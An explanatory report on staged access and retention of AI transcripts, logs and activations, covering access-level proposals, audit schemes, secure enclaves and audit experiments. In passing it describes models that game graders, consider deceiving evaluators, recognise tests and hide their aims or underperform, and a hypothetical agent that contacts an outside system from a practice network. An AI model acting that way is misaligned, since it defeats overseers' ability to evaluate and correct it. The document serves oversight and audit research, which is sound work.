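# Staged Access and Retention Policies for AI Model Internals and Logs

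## What records AI systems produce and what is lost when they are summarised

When a model answers a question or carries out a task, the computers running it can save the text it read and wrote, the commands it issued, and the numbers inside the network. Access policies set who may open these records, and retention policies set how long they are kept. Access is "staged" when it widens in steps, with more sensitive records going to fewer people under tighter conditions. This gives developers options between publishing everything and showing nothing.

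The two decisions depend on each other. A deleted record is closed to everybody, whatever the access rule, and a record that only its owner may open does little to check the owner's claims, however long it lasts. The parties with a stake in both are:

- the developer, which trains the model, often runs it as well, and so holds most of the records to begin with
- the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer's offices and systems for a period
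- the vetted researcher, an outsider whom the developer or some public body has approved to study particular records
- the regulator
- the user, whose own words fill many of the records (a business customer counts here, as does a person typing into a chat window)
- the public

The same document can be released in different versions to different audiences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an auditor's full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to outsiders.

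### What one run leaves behind

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act, read the result and act again. Suppose an airline asks an agent to fix a fault in its booking software.

An agent's run begins with a prompt, which contains the request and usually, before it, standing instructions from whoever set the agent up. The model may then write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Developers often show users only a summary of it. Next comes a tool call, structured text that makes the surrounding software do something such as open a file or run a command. The software returns the result and the process repeats, sometimes thousands of times. The transcript is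 the record of all this in order, including the chain of thought if someone has kept it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that the instructions come partly from the task's author, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider, so it can take real work to establish afterwards what the agent saw.

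The machines around the agent also produce logs, such as network logs, which list the addresses that the agent's computer contacted and when. If a network log comes from equipment outside the agent's software, gaps or false statements in the transcript do not affect it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, also distinguishes between recording from within the agent's software and intercepting traffic at its boundaries.

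Before each token, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The numbers that the network's layers compute to produce those scores are called activations, and they are not normally saved. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), current deployments offer almost no way to trace them, and only the final text stays visible.

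A monitor, a separate program and often another language model, may read along during the run and raise an alert when something looks wrong. At the end, a grader, perhaps a set of software tests, gives the run a score. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "log" for nearly all of this, from prompts and terminal commands to timestamps and scores. For access and retention, it helps to separate raw records from derived metrics. Raw records are data that the system wrote down while the model ran, such as transcripts, network logs, word probabilities and activations. Derived metrics are numbers or labels computed from raw records, such as alerts and scores.

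The value of a raw record as evidence depends on what the engineers thought to include. Wang and colleagues sort the contents of agent logs into execution context, inputs and results, runtime metadata such as timings and cost, reasoning, and permissions. They write that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, without the permissions, a reader can see that the airline's agent deleted a customer table but cannot tell whether anyone had authorised it.

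The model's identity is another easy thing to lose. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, set out a log format for coding agents with separate fields for the model that the user requested and the model that actually ran. In their example the request holds a general product name and the other field a dated release of it. (Both authors work for JFrog, a software company, and they describe a design without reporting any results from its use.)

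### Whose data is in the records

Records of evaluation runs usually contain the least personal information. In τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra, the agent serves a simulated customer and looks things up in a simulated database. Safeguards are needed mainly for the test itself, since an answer key that leaks into a later model's training data spoils the test. However, an agent that browses the live web during an evaluation can pick up real people's details.

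Training runs produce similar records. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software rewards the better attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one such training system, which records the exact tokens, their probabilities and, for some models, which internal components handled each token. These records include data from the people who wrote the tasks and documents, and from users if the developer trains on their conversations.

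The same system also discards a good deal of data. It can drop a group of attempts from its buffer because they took too long, because the weights that produced them are outdated, or because every attempt earned the same reward and so offers nothing to learn from. This is sensible engineering, but if every attempt at a task found the same way to cheat and got full marks, the group could be dropped for the last reason, and an investigator might want exactly those transcripts.

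When a developer's own staff use agents internally, the records contain information about colleagues. Kainan and Hershman propose attaching a signed statement to each finished piece of work. The statement must identify an accountable owner by login or email, and it can also list the human reviewers, the task title and the address of the code. Someone who read only the statement, and not the transcript, would learn who is building what.

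Customer conversations contain whatever people type or paste, which often includes facts about relatives, patients or employees who never consented. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts of chatbot data to find out whether users knew they were being recorded, and they treat filtering out personal information as part of preparing logs for study. A rule that suits logs of a simulated airline passenger does not suit these conversations, so a policy that refers to "logs" without saying which kind leaves it largely unclear how each kind should be handled.

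### What a score discards

When a scoring rule reduces a raw record to a metric, the record cannot be recovered from the metric, because many different records produce the same value. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, while the transcript of a 100,000-token run takes up about 0.4 MB, or 3.2 million bits. Text compresses well, so the transcript contains less information than its size suggests, but still far more than the score.

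Kirgis and colleagues give examples of what is lost when an agent's run is reduced to a score. An agent that passes a bug-fixing test may have understood the bug, or it may have copied the fix from the project's history. Two agents can get the same failing score when one made a typing error and the other deleted an entire branch of the code. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as an agent that never considered it.

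They also examined τ-Bench Airline, which is usually scored by the share of tasks an agent completes on all of five attempts. They used language models to judge transcripts from 13 models, then checked each question manually, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

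The doubling is less striking than it sounds, because removing tasks that nearly everyone fails will always raise the average score. If half the tasks average 40.0% and the whole set averages 20.8%, the excluded half must average about 1.6%. Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks with very low success rates. The finding therefore depends on the manual check that the tasks really were broken. Nobody could have made that check from the scores, because broken tasks and hard tasks both produce low ones.

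A second comparison from the same study avoids this problem. On the corrected tasks, two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same. But in the subset where the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which would matter a great deal to an airline choosing between them.

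Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find, so designing a better benchmark score, such as one that counts improper refunds, is not enough. Someone who thinks of a better score next year can apply it to this year's runs only if the transcripts still exist. Transcripts also let evaluators correct marking mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the nonprofit evaluator METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. An evaluator who has only the scores cannot mark the work again and has to pay for new runs, which will differ from the originals.

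Monitor alerts lose information in the same way. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find refusals, but they found a few and missed others that the models phrased differently. A count of flagged conversations depends on the flagging rule as much as on the conversations. Anyone who wants to test the rule needs the conversations it did not flag.

### How much space the records need

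If raw records are so useful, the obvious policy is to keep all of them. For text that is cheap. For activations it is not, and a real model shows why. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its openly downloadable models, gives the 70-billion-parameter version 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that each layer passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

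1.3 MB × 100,000 tokens = about 131 GB per run

The text of the run, at about four bytes per token, is 0.4 MB. The activations are about 330,000 times larger, counting only one set of numbers per layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project to make a model's internals easier to interpret, collected activations at three places in each layer. Doing the same here would bring the total to nearly 400 GB.

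Storage needs grow quickly across many users. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculated in *TOPLOC* that storing the last layer's activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to the same size of Llama model would take 6.7 terabytes. Storing all 80 layers would take about 540 terabytes. Some research projects store even more. Gemma Scope saved about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly 1.1 million gigabytes), and its successor, Gemma Scope 2, stored about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Compression helps somewhat, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for similar research, reduces the size of activations by a factor of up to 3.6 by rounding the numbers more coarsely.

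Some records are also much smaller than activations but hold more information than text. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider ran the model it advertised, saves the model's scores at each decision point, which take about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. The provider may delete them after a set period if the user has not asked for an audit, so the scheme sets the retention and access rules together. Ong and colleagues use an even smaller record, a fingerprint of the last layer's largest values that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The fingerprint can confirm that a set of activations is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the activations from it.

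| What someone keeps from a 100,000-token run | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 MB |
| Fingerprints, as in Ong and colleagues | 0.8 MB |
| Scores at each decision point, as in *IMMACULATE* | 100 MB |
| Activations, last layer only | 1.6 GB |
| Activations, all 80 layers, compressed 3.6 times | 36 GB |
| Activations, all 80 layers | 131 GB |

### Recomputing activations from tokens and a checkpoint

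There is usually no need to store activations, because anyone with the exact tokens and the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, can recompute them at every position, give or take rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying a provider's outputs, notes that this takes a single pass through the model and is often three to five times faster than the original generation, because the computer can process all the tokens in parallel. A checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. This is roughly the size of one long run's activations, but the same checkpoint can be used to recompute the activations for every run of that model.

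A saved chat may not be enough to recover the exact tokens a model produced, because it stores text, and converting that text back into tokens can give a different sequence. According to *Miles v0.1*, this can happen between turns when the software splits words differently, drops earlier reasoning, or rewrites the format of a tool call. Saving the token IDs as the model emits them avoids the problem.

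Several other things have to survive alongside:

- the results of every tool call, because a web page or a database may have changed by the time anyone looks again
- the precise model version, and for training runs the version at each turn, since the trainer can update the weights while an attempt is still going on
- the numerical precision at which the model ran
- the sampling settings and the random seed, if the question is whether the model would really have chosen those tokens

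The weights change with every update during training, so the model's internal states can be recomputed later only if the developer saved a checkpoint close to the right moment.

Even with everything in place, an exact repeat may fail. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that a model given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always take the most probable token. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

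The main cause was the load on the server. A busy server handles requests in larger batches, and batch size changes the order in which numbers are added. With specially written code that fixes the order, all 1,000 answers matched, but in a separate speed test fixing the order increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42. Hardware also affects the results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports results identical to the last bit on three GPU architectures, but only for a model's linear layers.

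Those 80 answers came from generating the text afresh, where one early difference changes everything after it. Recomputing from saved tokens is much more accurate, because the model processes the original text again and only small numerical errors remain. Ong and colleagues measured these errors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, over 2,000 queries, at the 2,048th token of the reply. Among the 128 largest values in the last layer, 99.5% had the same exponent, the part of a number that fixes its order of magnitude. Across all 4,096 values the figure was 91.5%, since rounding affects small values most. Karvonen and colleagues predicted each token from the recorded ones, using the same random seed, and matched over 98% of them. That is probably close enough to study what a model was representing at a given moment, but not to settle a dispute about exact values.

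Mixture-of-experts models, a common design among the largest systems, are harder to rerun exactly. Their layers contain many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice, so that a token that originally went to experts 2 and 7 goes to 2 and 8 on the second pass. Saved probabilities do not solve this, because *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows mathematically that two different routes can produce identical probabilities. The record therefore has to include the routing choices, which take up roughly 60 MB for a 32,000-token run in an example from *Miles v0.1*. Karvonen and colleagues add that the routing can depend on which other requests the server was handling at the time, so an exact repeat might also require keeping other customers' prompts.

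Recomputing also costs money each time. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once more, so they stored theirs. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar project with less disk space, regenerated them as it went. Both teams knew they would use every activation, but a developer keeping records in case of an incident expects to reopen very few. If the developer reopens one run in a hundred, recomputing costs an average of one hundredth of a regeneration per run, which may well be less than the cost of storage.

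Recomputing activations requires the model's weights, which developers of closed models guard more carefully than almost anything else they own. An outside researcher who receives the 0.4 MB of tokens therefore cannot get activations from them unless the developer runs the model for the researcher or opens a controlled interface to it.

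## Published proposals for levels of access

In what researchers call structured access, the developer keeps the model or its data on machines it controls, and outsiders work through an interface that limits what they can do. Several groups published schemes in 2026 that sort this access into levels. The schemes draw on literature reviews, workshops and practice in other industries, so they describe possible arrangements but don't show which ones work. They mostly cover tests of a running model and only occasionally address stored records.

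### The history, from 2019 to 2024

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. This kind of staged release controls only when each version becomes public. Everyone gets the same files at once, and the developer cannot take them back.

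Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper on structured access proposed controlling the interface through which people use a model. A developer that runs the model itself can give some people more access than others, record what each person does, and withdraw access later. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed researchers about what they would need from such a service, and divided access into functions such as sampling outputs, inspecting internals and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples.

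Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, are not rigorous enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. They wanted auditors to have white-box access to internals such as activations and gradients (numbers showing how a small change inside the model would change its output). They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and internal findings, which would include a developer's own test transcripts.

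### Three access levels

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combine these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
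|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, versions without safety training | Word probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning | Full activations, gradients and raw word scores |
| Developer's internal evaluations | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

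An evaluator at AL1 has transcripts, including the chain of thought, only for the tests it runs itself, and must rely on the developer's statements about the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI telling METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator could not detect a broken test from such a statement. Kirgis and colleagues found the faulty airline tasks by reading transcripts, and an outsider would need AL3 access to check a developer's internal tests in the same way.

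The paper is less clear about whether AL2 includes activations. Its general description of grey-box access includes the activations of inner neurons, and AL2 is supposed to be the grey-box level, but the detailed list for AL2 leaves them out. Two developers could therefore both claim AL2 in good faith when only one had shown any activations.

AL2 includes word probabilities partly because they save evaluators time. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only text needs 1,000 samples on average to see it once, but one who sees probabilities can calculate the probability of that exact wording in a single pass. Word probabilities also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who used them to work out the width of a commercial model's layers.

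The authors suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to deploy depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, and that the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week each. Some real evaluations therefore fell short of AL1, at least in the time allowed.

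### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code

The levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary tool meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared it, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't list what that means for each kind of test.

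The Code's glossary, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk (large-scale dangers from the most capable models). A developer may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. They add that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance.

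Under the glossary's test, access must suit its purpose. AL1 could be appropriate for a small update but not for finding out whether a model hides its intentions, even if no developer provided more than AL1. The glossary also defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as best, which gives developers some influence over the minimum.

Accounts of the Code also differ on who should get access to activations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 as promising external evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients and logits (the raw word scores). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the same examples for a developer's in-house evaluators. If the Institute's reading is right, external evaluators can already ask for activations where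 a test requires them, and AL3 is less experimental than Charnock and colleagues suggest.

### Evidence and assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues propose a wider kind of audit. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing a well-behaved public model reveals little about a riskier one that staff use internally. Their list of possible evidence has more than 30 entries. It includes raw records such as chain-of-thought traces, activations, logs of model outputs from evaluations, system logs, and records of how the company used its computing power. It also includes approval emails, board minutes, staff interviews and user complaints. Emails and interviews can show what managers knew about a risk, which model transcripts rarely do.

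They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- **AAL-1** takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor sees outputs, chain of thought and logits, but relies heavily on the company's statements. The authors' rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
- **AAL-2** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets samples of training and testing logs and repeats some of the company's internal evaluations.
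- **AAL-3** runs for several years, with white-box access to all models, detailed logs, and authority to examine any system or decision.
- **AAL-4** assumes that the company may be trying to deceive. It requires logs that reveal tampering, several independent audit teams, and inspections at short notice.

In January 2026 the authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

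An auditor who has only the samples of logs provided at AAL-2, rather than the detailed logs provided at AAL-3, can easily miss a rare problem. If one run in 1,000 shows a problem, an auditor who reads 500 runs chosen at random has a 39% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. These figures don't apply if the company picks the runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs as one defence against selective disclosure, and say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

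An AL describes what an evaluator is allowed to examine, while an AAL describes how much others can rely on the result. An evaluator who had every activation for one week would have AL3's access to the model but could not support a conclusion at AAL-3.

### The security case for less and the evaluators' case for more

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine the risks that such access poses to the developer. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. Their access-risk matrix rates each combination of access type and security failure as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack causing that failure would be much harder without that access.

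Permission to change a model's internals is rated the riskiest, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safety controls and weaponisation. Permission to read internals is rated high-risk for theft of the model and accidental exposure. Evaluation data and results, the row that would cover most stored test transcripts, is among the safest overall but is also rated high-risk for accidental exposure, so the main worry about transcripts is that someone will leak them by mistake. Vetting recipients does not remove that risk. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

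Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative. The ratings are based mainly on expert judgement and a few public incidents. Google supported the project. The matrix is probably more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to grant access, because it covers only the risks of access, not what an evaluator might find with it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues the opposite. It says recent models can often tell when they are being tested, so a model that hides its aims could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. According to Apollo, evaluators currently look for signs of this recognition in the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and its activations might still show it.

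Apollo Research asks for access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards as a minimum, and to activations by default when evaluators have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. It also asks for steering, which means changing activations while the model runs, for example to suppress its representation of "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour changes. Stored records cannot replace steering. Evaluators can use saved tokens and a checkpoint to recompute what the model represented during an old run, but they have to generate new text to find out what it would have done otherwise.

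Apollo proposes a parity rule, under which external evaluators would get functionally the same access that the developer's internal evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. This has an advantage over a fixed list, because outsiders' access grows as the developer's own methods improve. On its own, though, the rule would give a developer a reason not to examine activations, which is presumably why the proposal also includes a minimum. Apollo would itself benefit from this access. The proposal leaves the design of the secure infrastructure to the research community.

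### Computing on records without copying them

Much of the security risk comes from giving outsiders copies of the records. The holder of the records can instead run an outsider's code on them and return only the result.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial of a hosted interface at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, and gave outside researchers mock data to practise on. The researchers wrote code to test whether the recommendation algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner suggest using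 the same method on chatbot logs, for example to measure how often a chatbot gives toxic replies.

In this arrangement the company approves every question, so it also sees any test the outsider wants to keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) object in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that proposals to keep everything on the developer's servers protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. A developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them, even by accident.

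A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave. The chip produces a fingerprint of all the software running inside and signs it with a key that comes from secret numbers burned in at the factory.
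2. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with the one they expect, and send nothing if it differs.
3. Each uploads its secret material through an encrypted connection, and both approve the code.
4. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed on, and shuts down.

The developer could upload stored transcripts to the enclave, and the evaluator could upload a program that searches them for signs of cheating. The enclave would release only the counts. If the developer also uploaded the exact tokens and a checkpoint, the enclave could recompute the model's activations and run a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular concept in them.

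The trials so far are more modest. Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran an early trial with GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. In 2026 Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on secret prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the outputs. Both trials sent questions to a model and did not analyse stored transcripts. The closest precedent for analysing transcripts is the Dailymotion trial.

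The Gemini trial also required more trust than the full design. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in a form outsiders could inspect. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and it also vouched for the enclave, because its own services signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint. The whole trial ran on one graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, too little for the 140 GB checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the largest models are many times bigger. Trask and colleagues write that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort.

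Even with better chips, the fingerprint would prove to anyone studying logs which software ran, but not that the developer had uploaded every transcript unedited. Beers and Toner mention future safeguards against owners who delete logs before an audit, and the tamper-evident logging in AAL-4 has a similar purpose.

### An illustration with one transcript

This hypothetical example combines parts of the schemes above. A developer tests whether its agent can break into a practice network. In one run, the agent writes a working exploit for a widely used program, then contacts an address outside the practice network.

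| Part of the record | Member of the public | Vetted researcher | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Pass rate and number of runs | Score for each run | Scores and the grading code |
| Chain of thought | A summary | Redacted text, readable only on the developer's servers | Full text |
| Tool calls | A statement that the agent found a working exploit | The order of steps, without the exploit code | Full text, on a monitored company laptop |
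| Network log | A statement that the agent contacted an outside system | Counts from code that the developer approved | Full log |
| Activations | Nothing | The output of an approved probe | Activations recomputed from saved tokens and a checkpoint |
| Related material | The auditor's conclusions | Answers to further approved questions | Other runs, incident reports and staff interviews |

The public column follows Brundage and colleagues' idea of publishing a redacted report, and the researcher's column comes mostly from the Dailymotion procedure. The evaluator's column is close to AL3 but adds the interviews and incident reports from AAL-2.

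A member of the public learns that the agent left the practice network but has to rely on others to explain why. The researcher can see how often this happened across all the runs. Only the evaluator can compare the agent's reasoning with the network log to check whether it had noticed that the outside system was real. The exploit code is the most dangerous part of the transcript but does little to answer that question, so the researcher loses less when it is removed than when the chain of thought is removed.

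### Least access and unexpected leads

Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access they need for a specific evaluation, and that developers make it technically difficult to extract anything more. This standard practice in computer security limits what a careless or dishonest evaluator can leak and what a thief can do with a stolen password.

Auditors often do not know in advance what they need. Suppose the vetted researcher in the example has approval to study success rates, and one of the counts shows that 40 other runs also contacted outside addresses. The researcher now needs to read the network logs for those runs, but the approval does not cover them. Asking the developer for access reveals what the researcher suspects, and the developer then has a reason to refuse. Similarly, code written against mock data finds only the patterns its author thought to look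 for.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change an audit's scope as issues emerge and, at AAL-3, to examine anything. They also propose rapid escalation and independent mediation when a company and an auditor disagree about access, which would help the researcher in the example.

The two positions conflict less if the rules for reading differ from the rules for copying. An evaluator on a monitored laptop could be allowed to read widely but take away very little. Companies already use "clean rooms" in mergers, isolated environments in which a small team examines confidential files. Some risk remains because people remember what they read, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how between them. That risk seems acceptable for a small number of embedded evaluators, but it would be much harder to justify for hundreds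 of outside researchers, who would probably have to work with approved questions and an appeals process.

Least access also affects how long evidence lasts. Hurel and colleagues include contract terms requiring the destruction of data in their list of controls. If evaluators must delete their copies when a project ends, any later re-analysis depends on the copy held by the developer, the party under examination. In return for the deletion, a developer could agree to keep its copy for a fixed period.

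### What a single number hides

Numbered levels make it easy to describe an evaluation in one line. Hurel and colleagues use Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 throughout, and argue that common terms would give developers, evaluators and policymakers the same reference points for discussing access. However, they place several records differently from Charnock and colleagues.

| Record | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
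|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 | AAL-1 |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | AL1 | AL2 | Listed as evidence, without a level |
| Word probabilities or raw scores | AL2 for probabilities, AL3 for full raw scores | AL2 | AAL-1 |
| Activations | AL3 | AL2 for a selection, AL3 for all | Some internals at AAL-2, all at AAL-3 |
| Developer's own test transcripts | AL3 | AL2 for results, transcripts not listed separately | Samples of logs at AAL-2, detailed logs at AAL-3 |

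Proposals differ on what "AL1 access" includes, so an evaluator who reports it may or may not have read the chain of thought. In a test of deception, that difference could determine whether the result is meaningful.

Even within one scheme, the number can be misleading. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as including minimal information, but their list for it includes details of safety filters that they elsewhere class as substantial. They describe AL2 as including substantial information, but it reveals no more about training data than AL1 does. They also say that a developer may offer different levels on different dimensions, in which case it has no single number to report.

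Levels are still worth using despite these problems, but evaluators should publish the itemised list next to the number: which records they saw, in what form, for how long, and who chose the sample. It should also include how long the developer will keep each record. All three schemes omit retention periods from their level tables, so a developer could promise AL3 access but no longer have any transcripts to provide.

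## Experiments on how much deeper access improves an audit

The proposals for access levels are based on the assumption that auditors who see more will find more. Researchers can test this by building a known fault into a model, giving auditors different kinds of access, and counting how often they find the fault. In the experiments so far, some kind of deeper access usually helped, but the kind that helped depended on the fault. In a few cases, extra access or data made the audit less accurate.

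### Varying access, data and compute together

An auditor with limited access to a model can sometimes compensate by asking more questions or by using more computing power to analyse the answers, although arguments about audits tend to treat access as the only scarce resource. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, data and compute together on three audit tasks. In place of an auditor they used a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor could obtain from the model, such as replies or activations, and returns an estimate or a verdict.

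Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose something to measure whose true value the researchers already know, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's accuracy.
3. Design a probe and train it on examples that come with the right answer.
4. Set out the possible amounts of each resource. Access is a ladder. The bottom rung is the model's output, the next adds its raw score or word probabilities, and each rung after that adds the activations of one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), starting near the output and working back. Data is the number of queries or transcripts, and compute is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.
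5. Train and test a probe for every combination on this grid. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.
6. Repeat with other probe designs and keep the best result for each combination.
7. Draw level curves, which join combinations that give the same accuracy, much as contour lines on a map join points of equal height.

An auditor can substitute data for access, or access for data, if a level curve connects a combination with much access and little data to one with little access and much data. If the curve runs parallel to the compute axis, adding compute does not improve the audit.

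Only a researcher who already has full access and all the right answers can use this method. It can therefore inform rules about access, but an auditor could not use it during an audit. Each result is also only a minimum for what can be done with the given resources, because a better probe might do more with them.

### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

For two of the tasks, Goyal and colleagues audited models they had trained themselves. Each was a yes/no classifier with five inputs, three hidden layers and only 865 parameters.

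In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups in the share of "yes" answers they get from a classifier. The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers with a wide range of gaps and let the probe use between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. They scored it by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

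This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in outputs. Suppose both groups get a "yes" half the time and an auditor simply compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 with two queries per group and 0.1 with 50 per group. Looking inside the classifier does little to reduce that error.

The benefit of compute is harder to generalise, because some of the gain came from making the probe large enough to process its input. At 100 queries, that input had grown to 5,450 numbers, while the smallest probes could have only one neuron per layer.

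In the manipulation task, a hypothetical dishonest developer answers a query with the model's genuine response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task, and the probe had to label each answer as honest or swapped. The score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

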